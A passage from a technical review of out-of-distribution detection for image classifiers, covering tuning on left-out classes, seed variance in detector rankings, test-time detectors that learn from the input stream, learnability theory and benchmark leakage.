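The number of omitted classes also affects performance. For PLF on the ResNet-50, far-OOD AUROC was 93.3% with 50 omitted classes and 90.1% with 300. The selection rule chose 150, but choosing 50 would have cut the loss relative to OpenImage-O from 3.4 points to 2.0. Omitting fewer classes isn't always better, though. On ImageNet-200, PLF's far-OOD AUROC was 90.0% with 10 omitted classes and 91.2% with 40. The rule chose 10, which had the lowest overall average of the four options.

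### The cost of retraining

The left-out-class method doesn't change the original classifier, but it has to train many others. The full search requires 50 extra classifiers for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each network design on ImageNet-1K. Mondal and colleagues report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, which seems far too short to train even one ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They acknowledge that the extra computation could be a problem for image segmentation and large language models.

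The same retrained classifiers can be used to tune every detector, so they could be trained once and shared as part of a benchmark. A user who changes the training recipe would have to repeat the work, because the best constants may change. Someone who downloads a trained classifier may not have the recipe or the training data.

The method also removes OOD access only from the constants, not from the shapes of ReAct and VRA.

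### The same substitute for every method

Giving methods the same substitute for OOD data can also make a comparison more equal. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, gave FGSM images to every method they ran that needs OOD examples. These methods were ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, energy fine-tuning, a two-headed classifier called MCD and their own detector. They copied the results for *Generalized ODIN* from its original paper because its code wasn't public. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) had used a similar rule for rival methods, on the grounds that adversarial images give more realistic estimates than real OOD images.

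Erdil and colleagues' detector estimates the density of each channel of the network's features from ID training images. It combines the channels using weights from a logistic regression trained to separate ID images from FGSM images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the detector had the lowest or tied for the lowest FPR95 on all six OOD datasets.

All the detectors were tuned on the same kind of data, but their ranking still depended on the size of the FGSM shift. The table gives FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier at three of the five sizes tested. The main comparison uses a size of 1.0.

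| OOD data | Detector | Shift 0.01 | Shift 1.0 | Shift 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 44.3 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 17.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| SVHN | Energy, fine-tuned | 0.03 | 6.9 | 77.6 |
| TinyImageNet | Mahalanobis | 12.0 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| TinyImageNet | Kernel density | 32.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Energy, fine-tuned | 76.1 | 35.9 | 30.4 |

At a shift of 0.01, fine-tuned energy is almost perfect on SVHN and the Mahalanobis detector is the best of the three on TinyImageNet. At 1.0, the kernel-density detector is the best on both. Erdil and colleagues chose the size of the shift using held-out adversarial images, so they didn't pick it to favour their detector on the test sets. But a reader who saw only the results for 1.0 couldn't tell how much the ranking depends on that size.

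Using the same data for every method can also favor some methods over others. Liu and colleagues designed energy fine-tuning for a huge collection of real outliers. When fine-tuned on FGSM images instead, it did worse on TinyImageNet than the softmax baseline, at 35.9% against 28.4%. This comparison fairly tests the method without real outliers, but not as its designers intended it to be used.

A comparison can also be unequal because more settings are tried for some detectors than for others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) searched many settings for each method and kept the one with the highest mean performance for each type of OOD artefact. For one network, it tried 66 settings for the Mahalanobis detector and 330 for KNN. The paper argues that a fair comparison needs a comprehensive search because conclusions can depend heavily on the settings. But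 keeping the best of 330 results inflates a detector's score more than keeping the best of 66, unless the final score comes from different data.

### How large a gain has to be

Detector rankings can change even when no detector has any OOD data and their constants stay fixed. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Classification accuracy varied little (a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but KNN's AUROC on SVHN differed by 50 points between its best and worst runs, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last.

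The choice of model version had a similar effect. Three public versions of nearly the same ResNet had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but their AUROC on SVHN, with the largest logit as the detection score, ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. Drawing a different random sample of 10,000 OOD images from the same dataset changed AUROC by only about one point. Error bars that reflect only the sampling of test images therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

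Researchers often report leads much smaller than this. Szyc and colleagues list the two best detectors in each of eight comparisons from the first version of OpenOOD. The gap between the two ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and it was below one point in six of the eight comparisons.

However, whether a gain is real depends on how much the difference between the two detectors varies from one classifier to the next, not on a fixed number of points. The results of two detectors that use the same classifier may rise and fall together. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the energy score beat the largest logit in all ten runs, although its average lead was only 0.03 points and each detector's result varied by 1.3. On SVHN, the softmax baseline led KNN by nine points on average, but KNN still came first in at least one run.

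Suppose this difference is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is then about ±7.5 points with three retrained classifiers and about ±2.1 points with ten, so a two-point lead would not be convincing in either case.

By this standard, PLF's loss from left-out classes looks real. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 fell by 3.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two versions. ReAct's 0.06-point gain on ImageNet-1K comes from a single classifier and is best treated as a tie. ASH gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, but with a standard deviation of 2.9, so that result is also uncertain.

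Repeating an experiment with new seeds tests detectors on only one training recipe. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ReAct, ASH and SCALE (a relative of ASH that scales activations without pruning them) ranked at or near the top on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. SCALE had the best average rank across 56 classifiers, but it was only 5.2 out of 21.

Repeating a test with new seeds also doesn't show how a detector would perform on new OOD datasets. In the related field of anomaly detection, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) tested seven algorithms on 690 datasets in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*. The choice of datasets and constants changed the rankings much more than random seeds did. Seeds probably matter less there than in OOD detection because these algorithms don't use the features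 of a retrained neural network. Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than a tenth of the settings tested, and Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, far more than OpenOOD's five or six.

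## Detectors that learn from the unlabelled test stream

A user with no OOD dataset can tune a detector on classes left out of training before installing it. Once the system is running, a test-time detector can also learn from the unlabelled inputs it receives, without changing the classifier. Its score for an image then depends partly on the inputs that arrived with it or before it, whereas a softmax score depends only on the image and the classifier. Using these other inputs can add ten or more points of AUROC, but the gain varies with the mix of inputs in the test, which does not affect a detector that scores each input alone.

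### What a batch mean gives away

Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) on ID images and N(0.5,1) on OOD images. The two groups overlap heavily, so scoring images one at a time gives an AUROC of 0.64 and an FPR95 of 87%. If the images instead arrive in batches of 100, each entirely ID or entirely OOD, each image can be scored by the mean feature value of its batch. These means have a standard deviation of 0.1, so AUROC rises to 0.9998 and FPR95 falls to 0.04%. With batches from a shuffled stream containing equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the same score has an AUROC of about 0.51, because only a hundredth of each mean comes from the image being scored.

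In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) used the test batch's statistics with generative models, which estimate how likely an image is. Batch normalisation can use the current batch's mean and variance instead of those stored during training. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the stored statistics made SVHN images look more likely than CIFAR-10 images (2.44 against 3.48 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely). With each batch's own statistics, SVHN's figure rose to 11.10, while CIFAR-10's rose only to 3.51.

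To score a single image, Song and colleagues put it in a batch with training images and other images from its own test dataset, then measured how its likelihood changed as the share of test images rose. AUROC was close to 1 in most cases, but the other test images in an OOD image's batch were always OOD too. AUROC also depended on how many test images the batch could contain. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and ImageNet as OOD data, one model's AUROC was 0.89 when test images could fill up to 90% of the batch and 0.62 when the limit was 15%. Even at 15%, the rest of the batch consisted of known training images, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on a stream that mixes ID and OOD images.

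### Regression on a detector's own scores

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from an existing score and correct it using the other test images. Their method, RTL, takes a score s_i and penultimate-layer features z_i for each test image, and fits one weight per feature by least squares:

β̂ = argmin_β Σ_i (s_i − z_iᵀβ)²

The new familiarity score is z_iᵀβ̂. The method needs no labels, and errors in the original scores should partly cancel out over many images.

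Suppose, as an idealised case, that ID and OOD features have means μ_in and μ_out and the same covariance Σ, and that within each group the original score is unrelated to the features. If the score averages higher on ID images and the regression includes a constant term, the fitted weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_in − μ_out). Lee and Kang's formula gives the same weights, apart from the sign, for a linear fit to labelled images of the target dataset. So a mediocre score and an unlabelled stream can, in principle, replace target tuning.

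In an earlier version of the work, *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the regression cut the softmax baseline's FPR95 from 51.4% to 12.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 46.8% on ImageNet when the whole test set was available before scoring. An online version that processes the images in batches had an FPR95 of 15.1% on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, and Fan and colleagues conclude that batch size hardly matters. But each new fit also uses all the earlier batches, so most images benefit from the hundreds or thousands that came before them.

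The total number of images matters much more. The *Appendix of Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with five ID images for every OOD image. RTL raised the softmax baseline's AUROC by 6.1 points with 12,000 images and by 2.2 with 600, but lowered it by 2.4 with 240 and by 4.9 with 120. With 60 images, fewer than the network's 128 features, the regression reproduced the original scores exactly.

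The appendix also varies the share of OOD images, with 5,000 images in total. The table gives RTL's effect on AUROC, in points.

| OOD share | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.1 | +2.3 | +7.7 | −0.3 |
| 50% | +3.4 | +3.3 | +6.9 | +3.9 |
| 80% | +0.5 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| 90% | −1.7 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The best share of unfamiliar inputs depends on the original score, so a benchmark that fixes the share may favour one detector over another. The table also goes no lower than 10%, and many deployed classifiers probably see a smaller share.

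### A dictionary of suspected OOD images

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, extend KNN by storing test images that look unfamiliar. Their initial score, S_in(x), works like KNN's but uses cosine similarity instead of distance. As the stream arrives, OODD keeps the images with the lowest initial scores in a dictionary. The final score is

S(x) = S_in(x) − c₅(x)

where c₅(x) is the fifth-largest cosine similarity between x and the images in the dictionary. An image therefore loses points for resembling earlier suspects. To avoid starting with an empty dictionary, OODD fills it with low-confidence crops of ID training images. Its K comes from OpenOOD's tuning images, so the detector is validation tuned as well as adaptive.

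On CIFAR-100, OODD's far-OOD AUROC was 93.6%, compared with 82.4% for KNN, but its near-OOD AUROC was only 1.9 points higher. On ImageNet-1K, it gained 3.7 points on far-OOD data and 1.6 on near-OOD data, where its AUROC of 72.7% was below the 76.5% obtained by using the largest logit as the score. Near-OOD images are harder to detect, so the dictionary is likely to contain more ID images by mistake.

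Yang, Zhu and colleagues also ran OODD on three OOD datasets in succession, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The table gives AUROC for each dataset by its position in the stream.

| OOD data | No dictionary | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 83.7 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Places365 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 |
| SVHN | 84.2 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.1 |

The gain on Places365 shrank from 5.7 points when that dataset came first to 0.8 when it came last. The gain on SVHN was about 13 points or more in every position. So stored images from one source can be of little use for the next, much as Lee and Kang found for labelled images. A test that restarts the detector for each OOD dataset only measures the gain each dataset gets when it comes first.

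The order of ID and OOD images can also affect results. *TINS* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Its average FPR95 was 3.6% when all the ID images came first and 5.6% when all the OOD images came first. For InterNeg, a rival test-time method, the figures were 4.1% and 9.1%. *TTL* (2026), which also adapts a model of this type, tested three random orders, and its supplement reports AUROCs between 97.2% and 97.34%. Random shuffles have nearly the same mix of images at every stage, so this close agreement is weak evidence of how the method would perform when unfamiliar images arrive in bursts.

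### When the guesses are wrong

Without labels, a detector learns from its own guesses, and its mistakes can reinforce themselves. In *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored images by comparing their distances to ID and OOD neighbours, as an approximation to the density ratio. Average AUROC was 99.8% when they gave the detector 10% of the OOD test images, correctly labelled, but AUROC was 1.8% when the detector had to collect its own suspected OOD images, which means it ranked nearly all pairs of ID and OOD images the wrong way round.

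Their recommended detector, AdaODD, avoids this failure. It adds suspected OOD images to KNN's memory and gives extra weight to distances from them, which cut average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 30.8% to 7.2%. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues list a mixture of ID and OOD images among their additional settings, which suggests that the main tests presented OOD images alone. If so, every image AdaODD stored as OOD was OOD, and the main results don't show how false alarms affect it.

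### DART and changing conditions

The best argument for learning from the stream is that conditions change after deployment. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, propose DART, which uses no stored training statistics and works as follows:

1. Compute softmax scores for the first batch, split the batch into two groups at the threshold that best separates the scores, and average the features of each group. The two averages are the ID and OOD prototypes.
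2. Score each image in later batches by d_out/(d_in + d_out), where d_in and d_out are its distances to the ID and OOD prototypes.
3. Split the batch again using the new scores, drop images far from their prototype, and move each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average.

DART does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores. It also periodically checks whether the prototypes have swapped places, because performance collapsed under some image corruptions without this check.

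With ImageNet as ID data, DART's average AUROC was 96.1% on clean images and 89.1% when noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions affected both ID and OOD images. RMDS, which relies on training statistics, fell from 91.0% to 50.7%. ODIN scored 80.0% on corrupted images, nine points below DART. RTL scored 84.2% on clean images, below the softmax baseline's 86.9%, so the large gains reported in its paper don't carry over to every test.

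In the main tests, each run used a single OOD dataset, and every batch was half ID and half OOD. With a ResNet-50, DART's AUROC was still between 91.2% and 94.8% when two OOD datasets were mixed, but it fell to 68.1% when all five were. Mixing datasets can't change the scores of a detector that looks at each image separately, so its AUROC on the mixture is a weighted average of its AUROCs on the separate datasets. The softmax baseline's results on the pairs imply an equally weighted average of at least 78% over the five datasets, even if it did no better than guessing on iNaturalist, which wasn't in any of the pairs. DART therefore goes from well ahead of the softmax baseline to well behind it when only the composition of the stream changes.

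Lee, Yang and colleagues reply that such extreme mixtures are rare, since a self-driving car may encounter an unknown type of vehicle but won't encounter satellite images. This is a reasonable defence of testing one kind of novelty at a time. But the same camera photographs both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles, so DART's two prototypes could not use the differences between image collections that help them in a benchmark.

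They also acknowledge that batches with very unequal numbers of ID and OOD images can destabilise the prototypes, though they report reliable tracking with only 1% OOD images after a special initialisation. A batch with only ID images is harder to handle because the splitting step always produces two groups.

### When stream access is legitimate

A deployed detector may fairly use any unlabelled input it has received by the time it must produce a result. Someone sorting an archive of medical scans can wait until the detector has received every scan, so fitting RTL to the whole set is fair. A detector in a car must produce a result at once, so it can use only current and past inputs. RTL needs a batch of inputs, whereas the softmax score can be computed for the first image that arrives. Fan and colleagues argue that needing a batch is no disadvantage, because calculating AUROC and FPR95 needs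 one too, but only the researcher measuring performance has to calculate those metrics.

Even when access is legitimate, the test stream may be easier than a real one. If each batch is wholly ID or wholly OOD, the detector only has to classify groups of images, which is much easier than classifying single images, as the batch-mean example showed. A constant 50/50 mix can also help, though less obviously. Suppose a detector uses the same feature but scores each image by its difference from the batch mean, which would remove any shift that affects the whole batch. If every large batch is half OOD, AUROC stays at 0.64. If half of the batches are 10% OOD and the other half are 90% OOD, it drops to about 0.55, because the batch mean now also changes with the share of OOD images.

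Varying the mix of ID and OOD data has also had modest effects in some experiments. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) examines methods that update the classifier itself, and reports only minor declines when up to three batches of OOD images came between ID batches. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests another such method with OOD shares from 10% to 90%. The method's combined score for classification and detection dropped at 90%, but was still higher than those of the competing methods.

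### Matching the conditions

A detector that scores each image separately gets the same result on a given set of images however they arrive, but a test-time detector's result depends on the stream. Before ranking them together, a researcher should run both on the same stream and record each score when the decision is due, without rescoring early images later. The stream's share of OOD images, batch size, order and number of sources should match the intended use. If the intended use is unknown, the researcher should run the test-time detector on a range of streams, including one with no OOD images to measure how many in-distribution images it starts to reject.

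A detector's scores can drift as it learns, so a threshold set before deployment to accept 95% of ID images may later accept far fewer. Researchers should also fix the threshold, or the rule for updating it, in advance and report how many ID images the detector accepts. Updating the threshold alone can be useful. In an example with normal distributions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues lowered it from 1.96 to 1.35 and caught about 90% of OOD inputs instead of roughly half, while ID accuracy fell by four points. AUROC and FPR95 would show no improvement because the ranking stayed the same.

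Researchers can also give ordinary detectors access to the stream. Yang, Zhu and colleagues added OODD's dictionary to the largest-logit detector, which raised its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 79.7% to 86.6%. OODD's lead over that detector fell from 14 points to seven once both used the stream.

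## Whether a detector can do without assumptions about unseen data

Test-time detectors get information about OOD data from the test stream, and tuned detectors get it from images taken from other datasets. An ID-only detector uses neither source, but it still relies on assumptions about what OOD data look like. A critic of equal-access rules can therefore object that "no OOD information" is a matter of degree.

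The objection is largely right that no detector works against every kind of OOD data, and that a detector that works against some kinds therefore assumes, openly or not, that the OOD data will be of those kinds. It is wrong to conclude that, since every designer assumes something, a designer who takes the assumption from a histogram of the test data is only being more precise. This is because an assumption made in advance can fail on the test data, whereas a statistic measured on the test data fits them by construction.

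### Stand-ins for the OOD density

The most obvious way to detect OOD inputs without assumptions about unseen data is to reject any input that is improbable under the ID density, p_in. Zhang and Wischik argue that this confuses OOD inputs with outliers. Low density is a good test for an outlier, but an OOD input comes from another distribution, which may produce values that are quite probable under p_in. If the OOD data cluster narrowly around the centre of the ID data, even a perfect model of the ID data assigns them higher density than the ID data. Similarly, Song and colleagues' model, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Wischik do not consider such results paradoxical, since SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance.

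Low density also differs from a lack of samples. A normal distribution in many dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost no samples fall near there. A detector that scores inputs by density would therefore rate an input at the centre as more familiar than any training image, even though it resembles none of them.

Ranking images by p_in treats p_out as constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform noise would produce the same ranking, but they doubt that such a classifier would help much in detecting photographs of other classes.

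Zhang and Wischik find a stand-in for p_out in many other methods too. One method divides p_in by the density of ID images with random perturbations, which keep the background and destroy the object. Another adds the length of the compressed image, L(x), to log₂ p_in(x), which is the right correction if p_out is proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so that simple images are common among OOD data. Even a detector that rejects images when the entropy H(x) of the class probabilities is high fits the pattern, with

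p_out(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) p_in(x)

The same construction works for almost any familiarity score S. If p_out(x) is proportional to exp(−S(x)) p_in(x), which requires the average of exp(−S(x)) over ID data to be finite, then the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) is proportional to exp(S(x)) and ranks inputs exactly as S does. So nearly every score is the best possible score for some OOD distribution. This supports the critic less than it seems to, because the identity holds equally for a score chosen at random. It describes the OOD data for which a score would be optimal, and implies nothing about whether the designer had any information about real OOD data.

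### What ID data cannot determine

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm that receives only labelled ID data can approach the best possible detector. Their definition for AUROC uses a set of candidate scores and a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n ID examples, picks a score whose expected AUROC is within ε(n) of the best candidate's, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every pair in the set.

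They prove a necessary condition. Write A(O) for the best AUROC that any candidate achieves when the OOD data come from O. For any two OOD distributions that can accompany the same ID distribution, and any share α, learnability requires

α A(O₁) + (1 − α) A(O₂) = A(αO₁ + (1 − α)O₂)

This says that a single score can be the best for both.

The one-dimensional example, with ID data from N(0,1), violates the condition. The left side is 0.983, the best AUROC against either N(3,1) or N(−3,1) alone. Against an equal mixture of the two, the best score is −|z|, and its AUROC, the right side, is 0.967. More ID data would not help, because they don't show on which side of the ID data the OOD data will fall.

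Fang and colleagues show that the condition fails over the set of all distributions unless every candidate score orders inputs in essentially the same way. They prove a similar result for detectors that must accept or reject each input. For these detectors, the unknown share of OOD inputs is also a problem, because the best threshold depends on it.

Even if in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data never overlap, detection is unlearnable when the set of possible inputs is large enough and the candidate detectors have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for most neural networks. With a finite number of possible inputs, detection becomes learnable, but only if the candidates are extremely flexible. In the simplest case, with one ID class, they must include almost every way of dividing the inputs into ID and OOD.

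A more practical result covers a finite list of ID distributions, each with its own set of permitted OOD distributions. For bounded inputs, accept-or-reject detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each ID distribution and any tolerance, a single classifier comes within that tolerance of the best result on the ID data and on every permitted OOD distribution. Specifying which OOD distributions are permitted is an assumption about unseen data. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal algorithm, though they consider detection learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the ID data.

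These theorems support the critic's first step, but they set a severe standard because they compare a detector with the best score for each OOD distribution, chosen with hindsight. In the example, −|z| fails that standard but loses only 1.6 points on either side. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data required to vary from case to case.

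*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any ID distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. This result is not very informative, since an exact copy of the ID distribution would satisfy it. *GradPCA* instead proposes detecting inputs outside the region where ID data occur, on the grounds that the model is likely to fail there. This proposal also relies on an assumption about what users want from a detector.

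Theoretical limits also apply to detectors with OOD access. Lee and Kang cite the 2022 version for the point that a rule fitted against one OOD distribution is not generally guaranteed to work on another.

### What detectors trained on outliers estimate

If every detector has a stand-in for p_out, real outliers might seem the best stand-in available. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what several methods trained on outliers would estimate with unlimited data. Let q(x) be the probability that an image is ID rather than one of the training outliers, and c(x) the largest class probability given that the image is ID. The methods turn out to use three scores:

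- s₁ = q(x), for energy fine-tuning and for a classifier with an extra "background" class whose output serves as the score
- s₂ = q(x) c(x), for the same background-class network scored by its largest ordinary class probability
- s₃ = q(x) (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K, for outlier exposure with K classes

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s₁ is optimal and the factor c(x) can only worsen detection. The factor helps when the two distributions differ. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the source of training outliers. The average is over seven test sets, which do not include OpenImages.

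| Detector | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Background class, s₁ | 0.05 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 18.8 |
| Background class, s₂ | 1.7 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 16.5 |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |

The estimate of q(x) alone is almost perfect on new OpenImages images, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than a classifier trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, a similar discriminator accepted 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than guessing. Multiplying the estimate by c(x) recovers much of the lost performance. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ as the safest choice when the situation is unknown, because it depends less on the choice of training outliers.

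The factor q(x) contains measurements of a particular OOD collection, while c(x) contains only the general assumption that a classifier has low confidence in its label for an unfamiliar image. The experiment tests these separately, although they are combined in the objection. On CIFAR-100, the measurements hurt detection and the assumption helped. On SVHN the reverse was true, so a general assumption isn't always the better guide.

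### Atypical features and other distributions

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute the general assumptions. They argue that ID-only detectors measure whether an input's features are atypical, or whether the classifier is unsure of its label, and that neither is the same as whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane.

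In one test, a small ResNet was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, with dogs as OOD data. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. On ImageNet, detectors based on the logits did about as well as guessing on striped textures, which the classifiers labelled with as much confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs. Detectors can also mistake ID images for OOD ones. Classifiers have low confidence on ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and separating these from OOD images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

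To estimate how much of the error is avoidable, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD features, and tested it on held-out images. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. They also gave the Mahalanobis detector some access to OOD data, though less than the oracle had, by computing principal components from ID and OOD features together and keeping the number of components that worked best. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average over four classifiers. But the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD lowered AUROC on two other OOD datasets, Textures and iNaturalist.

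Li and colleagues anticipate several replies. One is that larger models will solve the problem. Larger models do help. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit had an FPR95 of 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pre-trained on internet data. But the oracle's error on the large model was still above 5%. Another reply is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

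Their evidence against relying on ID-only detectors in all cases is strong, but "irreducible" is too strong a word. A non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The oracle also learns from the target dataset, so it can use features that identify the dataset, as Lee and Kang's fits did. An ID-only detector therefore can't close the whole gap to the oracle without the target data.

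Their advice is also hard to follow. They want detectors to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. As they point out, Bayes' rule then requires the density of the OOD data. Someone has to supply or assume that density, and their experiment with principal components shows that one dataset can be a poor substitute for another.

### The value of a direction

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured the difference in performance between supervised and ID-only detection on images, documents and text. The work started with a detector that switches off some of a transformer's attention heads, records how its output changes, and summarises the changes in 77 numbers. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 settings, three network designs and seven datasets. According to Balachandran,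 no unsupervised detector matches this performance.

In the twelve clean settings with published results for all the main detectors, the supervised reader's median lead over the best unsupervised detector was about four points. Its largest lead was 29 points, on a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware. The two tied at 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and in one text setting the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.940 to the supervised reader's 0.918. The comparison is uneven because the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors used the network's full embedding, while the supervised reader used the 77 numbers.

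Supervised probes don't always do much better than unsupervised detectors. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, the best unsupervised detector averages 0.531, and supervised probes average only about 0.60 on some datasets. On those datasets, the features may contain little information that OOD labels could help a probe extract.

Balachandran explains the gap geometrically. If ID and OOD features are normally distributed with the same covariance, the AUROC of an ID-only Mahalanobis score depends on how far the OOD mean is from the ID mean but not on the direction, which a supervised reader can use.

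Knowing the direction of the shift hardly matters with one feature, but the advantage grows with the number of features. Take 100 independent features with variance 1 and an OOD mean three units from the ID mean. A score that uses the direction has an AUROC of 0.983, as in the one-dimensional example. The squared distance from the ID mean averages 100 for ID data and 109 for OOD data, with standard deviations of about 14 and 15, so its AUROC is only about 0.67. Knowing the direction therefore raises the AUROC by more than 0.3, and a modest OOD sample would be enough to estimate it. But a direction learned from one OOD dataset helps with another only if that dataset is shifted in the same direction.

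### A leak that lowered the scores

Balachandran also found that leakage can make ID-only detectors look worse than they are. On a benchmark of scanned documents, the 77-number detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had been trained on memos, the class labelled OOD, and those training memos were among the ID data used to fit the detector. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, which was scored as an error.

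Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network with five random seeds.

| Detector | Memos in training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| 77-number detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised reader | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The leak exaggerated the value of OOD labels. It barely affected the supervised reader, but the reader's lead over the best unsupervised detector was 37 points with the leak and five without it.

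Balachandran uses this pattern as a warning sign, flagging a benchmark if a supervised reader scores at least 0.95 while the best unsupervised detector scores below 0.65. In controlled tests on CIFAR classifiers, the rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and one of 32 clean settings. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which is a hard pair rather than a leak. The mistake therefore seems uncommon in standard image benchmarks.

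### Assumptions fixed in advance

The critic is right that a detector that assumed nothing about out-of-distribution data would have no reason to work. It remains to consider whether an assumption and a measurement differ only in precision.

Replacing the test set with images from a source that nobody in the field has used would separate detectors that only make assumptions about unseen data from detectors fitted to it. The energy score could be used unchanged, while target-tuned ODIN would need new constants and VRA-True would need a new activation function. If the energy score did well on the new images, that would support its assumption, because the score was fixed beforehand and could have done poorly. VRA-True would do well on almost any dataset after refitting, so we would learn little about the next dataset from its success.

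A detector can rely on a very specific assumption about unseen data and still be ID-only. For example, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) assumes that each OOD image shares the local features of one randomly chosen ID class but not its global features. A detector designed around that assumption would be ID-only if the designer had fixed it before looking at the test data, though the assumption might be wrong.

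A harder case is a rule designed after the field has spent years looking at the same test sets. The rule stays the same whatever test set it is applied to, so its result on a new source is fair. Its results on the old sets are less trustworthy, because researchers publish the rules that do well on them. Suppose they have tried 1,000 equally good rules, and luck with these datasets shifts each rule's average AUROC randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, the luckiest rule will look about 3.2 points better than it is. Real rules resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but many published leads are smaller than one point.

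The same rule can therefore be ID-only for one dataset and partly informed for another. ASH shows little sign of such selection, since on a ResNet-50 it beat the energy score by more on OOD datasets that its designers had not used in their ImageNet tests than on those they had.

A detector can also gain access to OOD data through its classifier. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, though their classification accuracy hardly differed. The score was the largest softmax probability, which has no constants and uses no OOD data. But ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so the network had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes. The advantage would probably disappear on a different test set, even with the same score and network.
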